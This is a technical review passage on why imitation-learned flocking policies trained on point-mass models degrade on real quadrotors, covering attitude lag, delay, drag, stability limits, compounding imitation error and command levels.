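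Holding each command for a control period $T_s$ also adds delay, because the aircraft acts on a command that is, on average, $T_s/2$ old. This delay is 9 ms at the 55 commands a second that Faessler and colleagues sent, and 60 ms at AirSim's average interval of 0.12 s.

How much delay a quadrotor tolerates depends on its controller. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) tests a standard quadrotor controller flying a circle with increasing latency. The controller remained stable at 0.06 s and failed at 0.07 s. The exact limit depends on the path and on how much error counts as failure, but the change was abrupt.

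### Thrust limits and drag

A quadrotor's rotors push in one direction, with limited thrust. If its maximum thrust is $r$ times its weight, it can hold its height while accelerating sideways at up to $g\sqrt{r^2-1}$. Gräfe and colleagues put $r$ at about 2 for the older Crazyflie and 3 for the brushless version, and the racing-style quadrotor of Faessler and colleagues had 4. These ratios give limits of 17, 28 and 38 m/s². The point masses in the main flocking experiment could accelerate at 100 m/s² along each axis, which none of these aircraft could do. They could also accelerate downwards at that rate, whereas an upright quadrotor with its rotors off accelerates downwards at only $g$.

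Working limits are often much lower. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2013) capped simulated acceleration at 6 m/s² to match its aircraft, which were the same type as those in the 2014 flights.

Drag grows with speed. Faessler and colleagues estimated drag coefficients between 0.24 and 0.54 per second, depending on the body axis and the path flown. At 4 m/s, the larger value gives a deceleration of 2.2 m/s², most of the 3 m/s² allowed in AirSim. They flew a circle of radius 1.8 m at 4 m/s using the same controller with and without drag compensation. The root-mean-square position error was 6.5 cm with compensation and 17.5 cm without it, and compensation helped from about 0.5 m/s upwards. Gräfe and colleagues left aerodynamics out of their model and considered that acceptable up to about 3 m/s. These findings are compatible because a ten-centimetre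 error matters much less when flying to a target than when tracking a precise path.

A model without drag can also fail to predict a loss of height. *Gradient-Enhanced Partitioned Gaussian Processes for Real-Time Quadrotor Dynamics Modeling* (2026) tests a controller designed for a simplified quadrotor model on both that model and a more faithful one. The quadrotor moved smoothly between waypoints in the simplified model, but in the other it lost height when it tilted and overshot, which the paper attributes to drag.

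A point mass keeps its speed without any command, but at the drag coefficients above, a level quadrotor loses half its speed in 1.3 to 2.9 s. The flocking formula contains only differences between vehicles, so no term in it opposes a slowdown that all of them share. The flock would gradually come to a stop, and the velocity-variance score would not show this because the vehicles' velocities would still match.

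### How lag destabilises a controller

Consider motion along one axis, with a controller that pulls the vehicle back to a target at $p=0$ and damps its velocity:

$$u = -k_p\,p - k_d\,v.$$

On a point mass, $\ddot p = u$ gives $\ddot p + k_d\dot p + k_p p = 0$, which describes a damped spring. Every positive pair of gains is stable. With the lag from above, the acceleration itself obeys $T_a\dot a = u - a$, and the equation gains a third derivative:

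$$T_a\,\dddot p + \ddot p + k_d\,\dot p + k_p\,p = 0.$$

To find where stability ends, look for an oscillation that neither grows nor decays, $p = \cos\omega t$. Substituting it and collecting the cosine terms gives $\omega^2 = k_p$. The sine terms give $T_a\omega^2 = k_d$. Both hold only when $k_d = T_a k_p$, and the controller is stable when

$$k_d > T_a\,k_p.$$

Delay in the spring force reduces the damping. If the force arrives $T_a$ late, it matches the vehicle's earlier position, roughly $p - T_a v$. The spring term then becomes $-k_p p + k_p T_a v$, and its second part pushes along the direction of motion, adding energy to the oscillation. The damping term has to remove that energy, which leaves an effective damping of $k_d - k_p T_a$.

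In the flocking formula, the velocity term between two vehicles has a gain of 1. When the attraction is set for a preferred spacing of 1 m, the spacing term $2/d^3 - 2/d$ has a slope of $-4$ at that distance, so $k_p = 4$. Rescaling by 6 for the AirSim test changes neither gain. The largest tolerable lag is therefore $1/4 = 0.25$ s. The table shows how a 10 cm swing evolves under these gains.

| Lag $T_a$ | Example | Each swing, relative to the one before | A 10 cm swing after five cycles |
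|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | point mass | 0.20 | under 0.1 mm |
| 0.19 s | Kamel and colleagues' hexacopter, in roll | 0.72 | 2 cm |
| 0.25 s | the limit | 1.00 | 10 cm |
| 0.30 s | | 1.26 | 32 cm |
| 0.47 s | DJI M100, first-order fit | 2.2 | 5.3 m |

A cycle lasts a little over three seconds in every row. The table assumes that the aircraft settles exactly at the commanded tilt. Real swings would stop growing once the thrust or tilt reached its limit. Even the hexacopter, which is stable, takes about five cycles to lose the error that the point mass loses in one.

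Other delays reduce the same margin. If the vehicle has no attitude lag but acts on late measurements, the delay limit for these gains is 0.23 s. If a finite control step is the only imperfection, stability requires $k_d > k_p T_s/2$, which allows steps shorter than 0.5 s, so a step acts like a delay of half its length. Roughly, the lag, the delay and half the step must total less than $k_d/k_p$. With a lag of 0.19 s, the exact calculation leaves 0.05 s for everything else.

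Drag has the opposite effect because it adds damping. A drag coefficient of 0.4 per second raises the limit on the lag from 0.25 s to 0.41 s. The omissions therefore partly cancel, and a point mass that leaves out all of them is more realistic in this respect than one that includes only lag.

The flocking flights near Budapest showed the same pattern. Vásárhelyi and colleagues report that repulsion strong enough to prevent collisions also causes self-excited oscillations when the system has a delay. Their repulsion grew only linearly as two aircraft approached, up to a cap, but oscillations still appeared in some situations. They stopped them by strengthening velocity alignment, which means raising $k_d$ in the equation above. In the earlier simulations of Virágh and colleagues, ten aircraft with a communication delay of 1 s oscillated without the alignment term. Around a fixed target, the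 oscillations shrank when alignment was stronger or repulsion weaker. Nine real quadcopters then flew for 20 minutes at 3.5 m/s, with small oscillations near the boundary of the flight area that soon died out.

Damping through very strong alignment slows the whole flock and can leave vehicles almost stuck where they started. Virágh and colleagues also warn against repulsion that steepens at short range, because errors in measured position then cause sudden changes in the command. The flocking expert's repulsion steepens this way, rising as $2/d^3$.

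### Velocity matching, step length and delay

Flocking depends mainly on the velocity term, which has limits of its own. Let $v$ be a vehicle's deviation from the velocity it should match, and $u = -k_d v$ the command. A point mass that holds this command for one step has

$$v_{k+1} = (1 - k_dT_s)\,v_k .$$

The deviation shrinks only if the factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $k_dT_s < 2$. At $k_dT_s = 1$ the deviation disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2 the vehicle overshoots by less at each step, and above 2 it overshoots by more.

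If steps are very short but the data are $\delta$ seconds old, the equation is $\dot v(t) = -k_d\,v(t-\delta)$. A constant oscillation needs the correction to arrive a quarter of a cycle late, and it has the frequency $\omega = k_d$. The limit is therefore

$$k_d\,\delta < \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The same limits apply to a network of vehicles, with the gain replaced by $\lambda_n$, the largest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which vehicles are linked. *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) gives the delay limit, which Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray proved, as $\pi/(2\lambda_n)$. *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) gives the version with an explicit gain and notes that exactly at the limit the oscillation continues forever. The step limit follows from the condition in *On the duality between consensus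 problems and Markov processes* (2025) that all eigenvalues of the one-step update lie inside the unit circle, except the one belonging to the common velocity.

The delay limit assumes that a vehicle's own velocity data are as old as its neighbours'. If only the neighbours' data are late, velocity matching by itself is stable at any delay. Attitude lag, however, slows the whole response, including the part that depends on the vehicle's own velocity.

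### The flocking expert's gain

When every vehicle responds to every other, all the relevant eigenvalues equal the number of vehicles, and so does the expert's gain. The numbers below are calculated from the published formula and settings; Tolstaya and colleagues do not report them.

In the main experiment, $k_dT_s = 100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which lets a point mass settle in one step but leaves little room for delay. If every measurement arrived one step (10 ms) late, the update would be $v_{k+1} = v_k - v_{k-1}$, and the controller would never settle. Starting from a deviation of 1, the sequence would be 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, repeating indefinitely.

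In the AirSim test, 50 vehicles at an average step of 0.12 s give $k_dT_s = 6$, three times the stability limit. Without clipping, each step would reverse the deviation from the average velocity and make it five times as large. Only clipping the acceleration at 3 m/s² keeps the motion bounded. This limits the velocity change to 0.36 m/s per step, so a point mass ends up within 0.3 m/s of the average and may jump back and forth across it indefinitely. Under the lag model with $T_a = 0.19$ s and no other delay, a quadrotor's velocity swings by about 0.2 m/s with a period of 0.7 s, and the vehicle tilts about 13 degrees each way.

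This swing probably did not cause the loss that Tolstaya and colleagues measured. The starting velocities spread over ±3 m/s, so a residual swing of 0.2 or 0.3 m/s adds little to the cost, which is consistent with the expert having the lowest cost in AirSim. The networks may also have a lower gain than the expert, because averaging over situations that look alike usually makes their commands milder.

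The 3 m/s² limit, or something close to it, probably applied in training as well. If the retuned point masses had kept the limit of 100 m/s², one step of 0.12 s could have changed a velocity by 12 m/s, and the expert would have destabilized the flock instead of settling it.

The neighbour-only rule has a lower gain. No eigenvalue exceeds twice the largest number of neighbours any vehicle has. On the starting grid, with 4.8 m between vehicles and a radius of 9 m, a vehicle has at most eight neighbours, so $k_dT_s$ is at most $16 \times 0.12 = 1.92$, just under the limit. A denser arrangement would use up this margin.

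### Paths that a quadrotor can follow exactly

A quadrotor can still reproduce many point-mass paths without error because it is differentially flat, meaning that a few of its outputs, together with their derivatives, determine its whole state and all of its inputs. These outputs are its three position coordinates and its heading.

Without drag, the argument starts from the velocity equation, rearranged as

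$$c\,R\,e_z = a + g\,e_z .$$

If the path is known, so are the acceleration $a$ and the vector on the right-hand side. As in PX4's conversion, this vector gives the thrust and tilt, and the heading fixes the remaining rotation. Differentiating once brings in the jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, and gives the body rates. Differentiating again brings in the snap, the rate of change of jerk, and gives the angular accelerations and hence the torques.

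Faessler and colleagues proved that all of this still works when drag is proportional to velocity, and their technical appendix corrects errors in the earlier proof for the case without drag. On their circle, at 4 m/s and a radius of 1.8 m, the acceleration towards the centre is 8.9 m/s². Without drag, the aircraft has to tilt by 42 degrees and produce a thrust per unit mass of 13.2 m/s², about 1.35 times its weight. The jerk is 19.8 m/s³, and dividing it by the thrust per unit mass gives a rotation rate of about 85 degrees per second. A quadrotor that can produce thrust of four times its weight manages this easily.

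Exact tracking needs several conditions:

- The path must be smooth enough for the snap to exist.
- The thrust, body rates and torques that follow from it must be within the aircraft's limits.
- The thrust must not fall to zero, as it does in free fall, because its direction then no longer fixes the tilt.
- The aircraft has to know the path slightly in advance.

The last condition is the hardest for a learned policy to meet. Faessler and colleagues computed the body rates and angular accelerations from a reference path and sent the body rates to the aircraft along with the thrust, so it began to rotate before it needed the new tilt. A policy that outputs one acceleration per step supplies no jerk or snap, so the aircraft starts to rotate only when the command changes.

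The lag distorts fast commands more than slow ones. Suppose the lag is 0.19 s and the commanded acceleration rises and falls smoothly. With a period of 10 s, the largest difference between commanded and produced acceleration is 12% of the command's peak. With a period of 1 s, it is 77%, and the aircraft reaches only 64% of the peak. When the command changes abruptly, the aircraft makes about 5% of the change after one step of 0.01 s and about 47% after one of 0.12 s.

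Flocking on point masses produces many jumps in the commanded acceleration. When a neighbour moving 3 m/s faster or slower leaves communication range, a term of 3 m/s² disappears from the neighbour-only command between one step and the next. The repulsion also changes steeply at short range. The regression loss does not penalise these jumps, because it compares the network with the expert separately at each instant.

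The fastest flights, however, need sharp changes in acceleration. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021) points out that polynomial paths, the usual way to keep jerk and snap smooth, cannot use the aircraft's full acceleration throughout a flight, because they reach the limits only at isolated points unless they stay there constantly. An expert restricted to gentle commands would be easier to transfer from a point mass to a quadrotor, but it would be slower to match velocities or avoid a collision.

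Flight tests also show that a simplified model reduces performance most in abrupt manoeuvres. Kamel and colleagues compared two predictive controllers on their hexacopter. Both included the attitude lag, but one used equations linearised around hover and the other used the full coupling between tilt and thrust. In hover, their errors were similar, 1.8 cm for the linear controller and 2.1 cm for the full one. When the target position jumped, the full controller responded faster and without noticeable overshoot. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar difference in training for catching a moving target, a task with little time to spare. Policies trained on full quadrotor dynamics were more accurate than policies trained on a point mass.

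## How imitation errors grow when the dynamics change

Lag alone can make a controller with fixed gains unstable on a quadrotor. A network trained by imitation runs the same risk, and it also copies its expert imperfectly. Three errors separate its flight from the expert's:

- Copying error is the difference between the network's action and the expert's at states like those in the training data.
- Distribution shift makes that difference larger, because the network's own mistakes take the vehicle to states with little or no training data.
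- Model mismatch means that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state on the target than on the source.

Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, separate the effect of mismatch from the other two with the triangle inequality. Write $x^S$ for a flight on the source dynamics and $x^T$ for one on the target, with the policy as a subscript: $\hat\pi$ for the network and $\pi^*$ for the expert. In simplified form,

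$$\|x^T_{\hat\pi} - x^S_{\pi^*}\| \;\le\; \|x^S_{\hat\pi} - x^S_{\pi^*}\| \;+\; \|x^T_{\hat\pi} - x^S_{\hat\pi}\|.$$

The term $\|x^S_{\hat\pi} - x^S_{\pi^*}\|$ measures how far the network's flight differs from the expert's on the source model, so it includes both the copying error and the distribution shift that follows from it. The term $\|x^T_{\hat\pi} - x^S_{\hat\pi}\|$ measures how differently the same network flies the two vehicles, and it generally stays above zero even if the network copies the expert perfectly. The error is measured against the expert's flight on the source model, so a quadrotor has zero error only if it flies exactly like a point mass.

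### A recursion for the deviation

The same idea works one step at a time. Let $y_k$ be the state of the expert's flight on the source dynamics $f_S$, and $x_k$ the state of the network's flight on the target dynamics $f_T$. A quadrotor has more state variables than a point mass, so the comparison covers only position and velocity, and the effect of tilt counts as model error. Adding and subtracting two terms gives

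$$x_{k+1}-y_{k+1} = \underbrace{f_T(x_k,\hat\pi(x_k)) - f_S(x_k,\hat\pi(x_k))}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{f_S(x_k,\hat\pi(x_k)) - f_S(x_k,\pi^*(x_k))}_{\text{copying error}} + \underbrace{f_S(x_k,\pi^*(x_k)) - f_S(y_k,\pi^*(y_k))}_{\text{old deviation, one step later}}.$$

Let $e_k = \|x_k - y_k\|$ be the deviation. Suppose that the model error is at most $\delta$, that the copying error changes the next state by at most $\epsilon$, and that one step of the expert's closed loop multiplies any deviation by at most $L$. Then

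$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \epsilon + \delta .$$

If the two flights start in the same state, the deviation after $K$ steps is at most

$$e_K \le (\epsilon+\delta)\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

The table gives this limit for a combined error $\epsilon+\delta$ of 0.05 per step.

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 58 |

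At $L=0.9$ the deviation levels off at $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$, where each step removes as much of the old deviation as the new error adds. At $L=1.1$ it grows without limit, and more accurate imitation helps little, since halving the error per step delays the same deviation by only about seven steps. Keeping the deviation below 0.5 for 50 steps would require an error of about 0.0004 per step, less than a hundredth of the original. These calculations give upper bounds on the deviation, since real errors point in different directions and partly cancel.

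So far $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ were constants, but both usually grow as the vehicle leaves the expert's path. If the copying error rises by $D$ for each unit of deviation and the model error by $M$, the recursion becomes

$$e_{k+1} \le (L + D + M)\,e_k + \epsilon_0 + \delta_0 ,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$ are the errors on the expert's path. Distribution shift enters through $D$. Mismatch enters twice, as a constant error $\delta_0$ and as an increase $M$ in the multiplier. With $L=0.9$ and $D=0$, a value of $M=0.2$ is enough to move from the left column of the table to the right one. Enough attitude lag has a similar effect on the flocking gains, whose swings then grow instead of shrinking.

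The loss that Tolstaya and colleagues measured in AirSim looks more like a higher plateau than exponential growth, because every network still had a lower cost than the neighbour-only controller. The groups that flew away from the flock are closer to the middle column, because nothing corrected their difference in velocity and their distance from the flock kept growing.

A single multiplier per step is a crude description of a real vehicle. A point mass with a small velocity error first moves away from its target, and only later does the damping bring it back. Control theorists therefore allow for temporary growth. In the definition that Simchowitz and colleagues use, a system is exponentially stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that any two flights satisfy

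$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\| .$$

The effect of a difference between starting states fades, as does the effect of each difference between commands. A constant command error of size $\eta$ then causes a deviation of at most $C\eta/(1-\rho)$, which is $C$ times the plateau from the recursion.

The definition applies to a vehicle flying fixed commands (open loop) or to a vehicle together with a policy (closed loop). *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes how to estimate the open-loop rate at a given state. The procedure disturbs one action by about the trained policy's typical error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and records how the deviation changes. The closed-loop rate depends on both the vehicle and the policy, so estimating it requires a trained policy, and a closed-loop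 rate measured on a point mass does not carry over to a quadrotor.

### A perfect copy can still fail

Even if the network copied the expert exactly at every state, the model error would remain, and the multiplier could still exceed 1 if the expert's actions did not suit the quadrotor.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of systems in which imitation fails badly. Each system has two state variables and returns to rest without control input. The numbers here come from setting the one free parameter in the systems' matrices to 0.4.

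In system 1, each step multiplies the first variable by 1.4, and only its coupling to the second variable brings it back to rest. The expert for system 1 cancels this factor with a gain of −1.4. In system 2, the factor is −0.9, and the expert cancels it with a gain of 0.9. With its own expert, either system brings the first variable to zero in one step. Swapping the experts makes the first variable grow in magnitude by a factor of 2.3 at each step, so a 1 mm deviation exceeds 4 m after ten steps.

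This failure involves no learning. Each system is harmless on its own, each expert does its own task well, and the two closed loops are identical as long as each expert controls its own system. The pair is artificial, but it shows that good behaviour on the source model alone guarantees nothing about the target.

### Exponential growth without any change in dynamics

The worst-case bound of Ross and colleagues, $T^2\epsilon$, is based on how often a policy picks the wrong action. This works when there are only a few possible actions, as in a game with a few buttons. When actions are continuous, a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's action, so it is wrong nearly every time and the bound is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a function on an interval that a learner can fit to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, even though the probability of matching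 it exactly at a new point is zero.

They therefore measure errors by size, and they make the problem look as easy as possible:

- The dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and they stay fixed. The policy runs on the same system that produced the demonstrations.
- The expert is also deterministic and smooth, and its demonstrations contain no noise.
- The system is exponentially stable both in open loop and together with the expert.
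- The learner has $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It does not know the dynamics, and it cannot try out its policy or ask the expert for more labels.

Their main theorem concerns "simple" policies. These respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add at most a random noise that does not depend on the state. An ordinary network trained by regression, with smooth activations and no memory, belongs to this class. The theorem states that there is a family of such problems in which regression achieves a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states, but every algorithm that returns simple policies has, on at least one problem in the family, an error in use of at least a constant times

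$$\min\{\,1.05^H\,\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\}.$$

Here $L$ limits how steep the policy may be and $M$ limits how curved it may be (they are not the $L$ and $M$ of the recursion). The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200, the number of steps in one training flight of the main flocking experiment. The error stops growing once it reaches the cap.

The proof uses the two systems above. In half of the demonstrations, the first variable starts at zero and stays there, so these demonstrations are the same for both systems and contain no information about the right gain. If the network learns gain $a$, deviations are multiplied by $1.4+a$ on one system and by $-0.9+a$ on the other. These multipliers always differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more, and deviations grow on that system. The other demonstrations start in a region where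 the expert follows a curved function that finite data cannot determine exactly, and the remaining error there causes the first small deviation.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a system of this kind. During training, the loss on held-out data fell, but the networks' error when controlling the system rose. Commands drawn at random did better than every learned policy. The effect of random commands dies out in a stable system, whereas a network with the wrong gain reacts to its own deviation and enlarges it.

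If the system may be unstable in open loop, any algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can have an error in use as large as a constant times $2^H\epsilon_n$, up to a fixed cap, even though the expert stabilises the system. Giving the learned policy memory, randomness or abrupt responses doesn't help. A point mass commanded by acceleration is unstable in open loop, because two point masses that start with different velocities and receive the same commands drift apart forever.

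In the unstable case, the theorem requires $H \le \tfrac12 e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, so a flight of 200 steps needs at least 48 state variables. A single quadrotor has far fewer. Twelve point masses moving in a plane have exactly 48, so a flock can be large enough to meet the condition, but the theorem does not imply that flocks behave this way.

If the network and the vehicle form an exponentially stable loop, the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the regression error, however long the flight. A policy with memory can also avoid the error growth in the stable construction. In a one-dimensional version, it compares its last command with the state that followed, identifies which system it is controlling, and chooses the matching gain.

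Policies trained by plain regression can avoid rapid error growth if they have better data. If the expert stabilises the system and its states are spread widely enough at every step, the policy's error in use grows only in proportion to $H$, even when the system is unstable in open loop. The states are spread widely enough when their probability density varies smoothly and little of it lies near the edge of the region they cover. Demonstrations that all follow nearly the same path do not meet this condition.

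Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a related result for deliberately added noise. They add random noise to the expert's commands before the vehicle executes them, but record the clean commands in the dataset. Some flights have no added noise. The noise pushes the vehicle in the directions in which the closed loop amplifies command errors, so the dataset includes the expert's corrections. The method needs only one round of collection.

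The flocking expert produces narrow data if it controls the flock alone, because the flock would already have settled for most of a 200-step flight. The learner's own actions, which DAgger mixes in, probably supplied much of the variety.

These theorems all concern one fixed system. The lower bounds still hold when the dynamics may change, because the possible cases include no change, so the worst case is at least as bad. The positive results do not carry over, because they assume that the demonstrations come from the system the policy will control and that the expert stabilises that system. Moving to a quadrotor can break both assumptions.

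The lower bounds also require that the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the system could consider only policies that stabilise it, and so avoid the growth in error. An engineer who trains on a point mass knows the point-mass dynamics exactly and can test the closed loop there without risk, but still does not know how the quadrotor will respond.

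### What DAgger repairs

Training with DAgger lowers $D$ in the recursion because the network then has data near its own path as well as the expert's. With enough data and a large enough network, DAgger also lowers $\epsilon_0$.

Running DAgger on the source model cannot change $\delta_0$ or $M$, because the dataset contains no information about how the target differs. If the 0.05 from the table consists of 0.03 copying error and 0.02 model error, and DAgger removes the copying error entirely, the deviation with $L=0.9$ would level off at 0.2 instead of 0.5. With $L=1.1$, it would still be about 23 after 50 steps.

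Correcting distribution shift on the point mass does not fully correct it on the quadrotor, because the same network takes the quadrotor to different states. Running DAgger on the quadrotor removes this problem, but the labels still come from the same expert. The network learns something useful if the expert's commands suit the quadrotor, as they apparently did in AirSim, but it will learn to oscillate if the expert itself oscillates on the quadrotor.

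### Guarantees when the dynamics differ

Much of the theory on imitation under changed dynamics deals with the reverse case, where the learner can practise on its own vehicle but the demonstrations come from another. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) uses different gravity as its example. Its learner copies the expert's states rather than the expert's actions, because the same action may have a different effect.

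Copying the expert's states fails when the learner cannot reach them. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that some or all of the expert's one-step moves may be impossible under the learner's dynamics. It replaces each of these with a move to a reachable state close to the intended one. A quadrotor, for example, cannot reverse its acceleration within one step as a point mass can.

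*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) bounds the loss in performance for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's goal as a reward and then finds a policy that pursues it. The bound depends on a distance between the two dynamics, defined as the largest difference over all states and actions between their probability distributions of the next state. This distance is of little use for noise-free simulators, because two deterministic models whose predictions differ by a millimetre assign all of their probability to different points, which gives the maximum distance of 2. A bound for quadrotors needs a distance that depends on how far apart the predicted states are, as $\delta$ does in the recursion.

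Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues give a surprising positive result for action chunking, in which a policy outputs a sequence of commands and the vehicle executes them without new measurements in between. If the real system is exponentially stable in open loop and the policy stabilises some simulated model, then long enough chunks also stabilise the real system, no matter how much the simulated model differs from it. During a chunk, the vehicle's own stability shrinks deviations before the network can react to them and make them worse.

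This guarantee gives limited assurance for the move from a point mass to a quadrotor. It ensures stability but not good performance, and the accompanying performance bound requires a small imitation error on demonstrations from the real system. A quadrotor commanded by acceleration is also not open-loop stable unless an underlying tracking controller stabilizes it. The chunks may have to be long, too. If deviations shrink by 10% per step, reducing one tenfold takes 22 steps, or 2.6 s at AirSim's average interval, which is a long time for a flock to fly without new observations.

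Gahlawat and colleagues bound the two terms of their decomposition separately. They reduce the copying term by training the network to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions, so that it responds to a small deviation as the expert would. This lowers $D$, and the bound on the copying term shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. They handle the mismatch term by adding a low-level controller that predicts the next state from the nominal model, compares the prediction with the measurement and corrects the command. The bound on the mismatch term does not depend on $n$, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

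In simulation on a system with four state variables, an imitation policy trained on 20 expert trajectories worked on the nominal model but became unstable once unknown forces and noise were added. Adding a low-level controller made the system stable again and kept it close to the expert's flight.

The guarantee assumes that the nominal system contracts at a known rate under the expert, and that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on time and state and grows within known limits. Attitude lag does not fit these assumptions because it depends on the commands and adds a variable, the tilt, that a point mass does not have. The theory would fit better if the nominal model included the tilt and left only drag or an unknown mass unmodeled.

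A common alternative is to build a safety margin into the expert. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks that copy a predictive controller and still satisfy its constraints, because the controller is designed to tolerate some error. If the network flies a different vehicle, the same margin must also cover the model error, so a network accurate enough for the source model may use up the margin on the target vehicle.

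Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, allow the dynamics to change by any amount. If the expert visits entirely different states under the target dynamics than under the source dynamics, even infinite source data cannot determine the right actions in those states. The paper therefore lets the policy stop or hand control back to the expert.

The method keeps a set of candidate policies that all agree with the demonstrations and flies one of them. A few others serve as validators, and the vehicle stops as soon as any of them would act differently from the policy being flown. The method guarantees that the policy rarely stops on the source dynamics and that, on the target dynamics, its cost up to the moment it stops is close to the expert's. The amount of data needed depends on the number of candidate policies and the largest possible total cost, but not directly on the length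 of the flight.

The learner needs an extra dataset of the same expert controlling the target, although the recordings may contain only states and no actions. The expert must also belong, at least approximately, to the set of candidates. Because the guarantee compares the policy with the expert on the target, it is of little use if the expert flies the target badly.

Goel and colleagues trained a policy on 30 demonstrations from the source and let the expert take over when the policy stopped. On a pendulum made 40% heavier, the method closed 99.8% of the gap between the plain imitation policy and the expert, and the policy stopped in only 2.4% of episodes on the original pendulum. On a simulated two-legged walker with its motor torque cut to 40%, the method closed 51% of the gap. When they reduced the torque only to 60% or added wind, it closed 11% to 14%, and after a single shove at the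 start it closed none. They attribute the weak results to changes that did not lead to unfamiliar states, or led to them too late for the expert to recover.

When the expert is a formula, as in flocking, anyone who can record the expert's states on the target can also compute its actions there and train on them directly. The method is more useful for experts whose commands nobody recorded. It might also miss the kind of mismatch that a quadrotor introduces, because a flocking network receives neighbours' positions and velocities but no tilt. Its inputs can therefore stay within the range seen in training while the vehicle responds late to every command.

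## What the network commands, and the controller beneath it

The tracking controller below a network compares each command with the measured motion and corrects the difference, often hundreds of times a second. These corrections reduce the effect of some of the training model's errors on the network. With higher-level commands, the controller compensates for more of these errors, but the network has less control over the aircraft.

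### Four levels of command

| Command | Controllers below the network | Errors they mostly absorb | What still reaches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint or velocity | position or velocity, attitude, body rate | tilt geometry, wrong mass or inertia, steady drag | slow response, errors in the estimated state, limited agility |
| Acceleration or attitude | attitude, body rate | wrong inertia, uneven torques | attitude lag, drag, wrong thrust scale |
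| Collective thrust and body rates | body rate | wrong inertia, uneven torques | the task of tilting, drag, wrong thrust scale, a short lag |
| Single-rotor thrusts | none | none | everything, including motor lag |

A velocity controller with an integral term keeps adjusting its output until the velocity error is gone, so it can cancel an error in the assumed mass or a steady wind. When the network commands acceleration instead, the attitude controller beneath it corrects only the attitude, so the network must compensate for drag or for motors that produce less thrust than expected.

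A policy trained on a point mass can use only the top two levels, because a point mass has no attitude to control. The point-mass model looks more realistic if the lower controllers are fast. *Flatness-based Quadcopter Trajectory Planning and Tracking with Continuous-time Safety Guarantees* (2021) assumes a fast body-rate controller and, after a change of inputs, treats the quadrotor as a double integrator.

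### What happens at each level when the model is wrong

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, compared three of these levels. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good flights instead of copying an expert, to train policies to follow more than 600 reference paths. All the policies had the same inputs and network architecture and sent 50 commands a second.

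They then tested ten policies of each kind in two simulators. The matched simulator was identical to the one used in training. The mismatched one had a far more detailed model of the aerodynamic forces, fitted to real flight data, and a control delay of 20 ms. The table gives the average position error in centimetres, with the matched result first.

| Path | Peak speed | Rotor thrusts | Thrust and body rates | Velocity |
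|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 m/s | 1.0 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 7.0 / 6.7 |
| Slow random path | 3.9 m/s | 1.5 / 12.0 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 15.4 / 17.8 |
| Fast random path | 8.9 m/s | 3.0 / 17.6 | 2.0 / 2.6 | 85.7 / 78.9 |
| Easiest race | 10.5 m/s | 5.0 / crash | 5.0 / 5.6 | 121 / 144 |
| Hardest race | 14.2 m/s | 9.2 / crash | 12.3 / 14.9 | 198 / 177 |

Mismatch hurt the rotor-thrust policies most. It barely affected the velocity policies, but these were already much less accurate on fast paths, because a velocity command does not represent what a quadrotor can physically do. The thrust-and-rate policies were nearly as accurate as the rotor-thrust policies in the matched simulator and lost little accuracy in the mismatched one.

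The two results in each cell come from different policies. For the mismatched test, Kaufmann and colleagues trained with randomised mass, inertia, drag and gravity, so the table probably understates how much mismatch would degrade a policy trained without randomisation. A result is listed as "crash" if at least one of the ten policies crashed. An optimisation-based controller that commanded rotor thrusts also crashed on two of the races, while its thrust-and-rate version completed all of them. This suggests that the command level matters even without learning.

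Delay explains part of the difference. With thrust-and-rate commands, a controller on the aircraft stabilises the rotation using an onboard gyroscope, so a radio delay affects only the network's loop. A network that commands rotor thrusts has to stabilise the rotation itself, using delayed measurements. In simulation, the thrust-and-rate policies still hovered well with a 60 ms delay, but they crashed when racing with the same delay.

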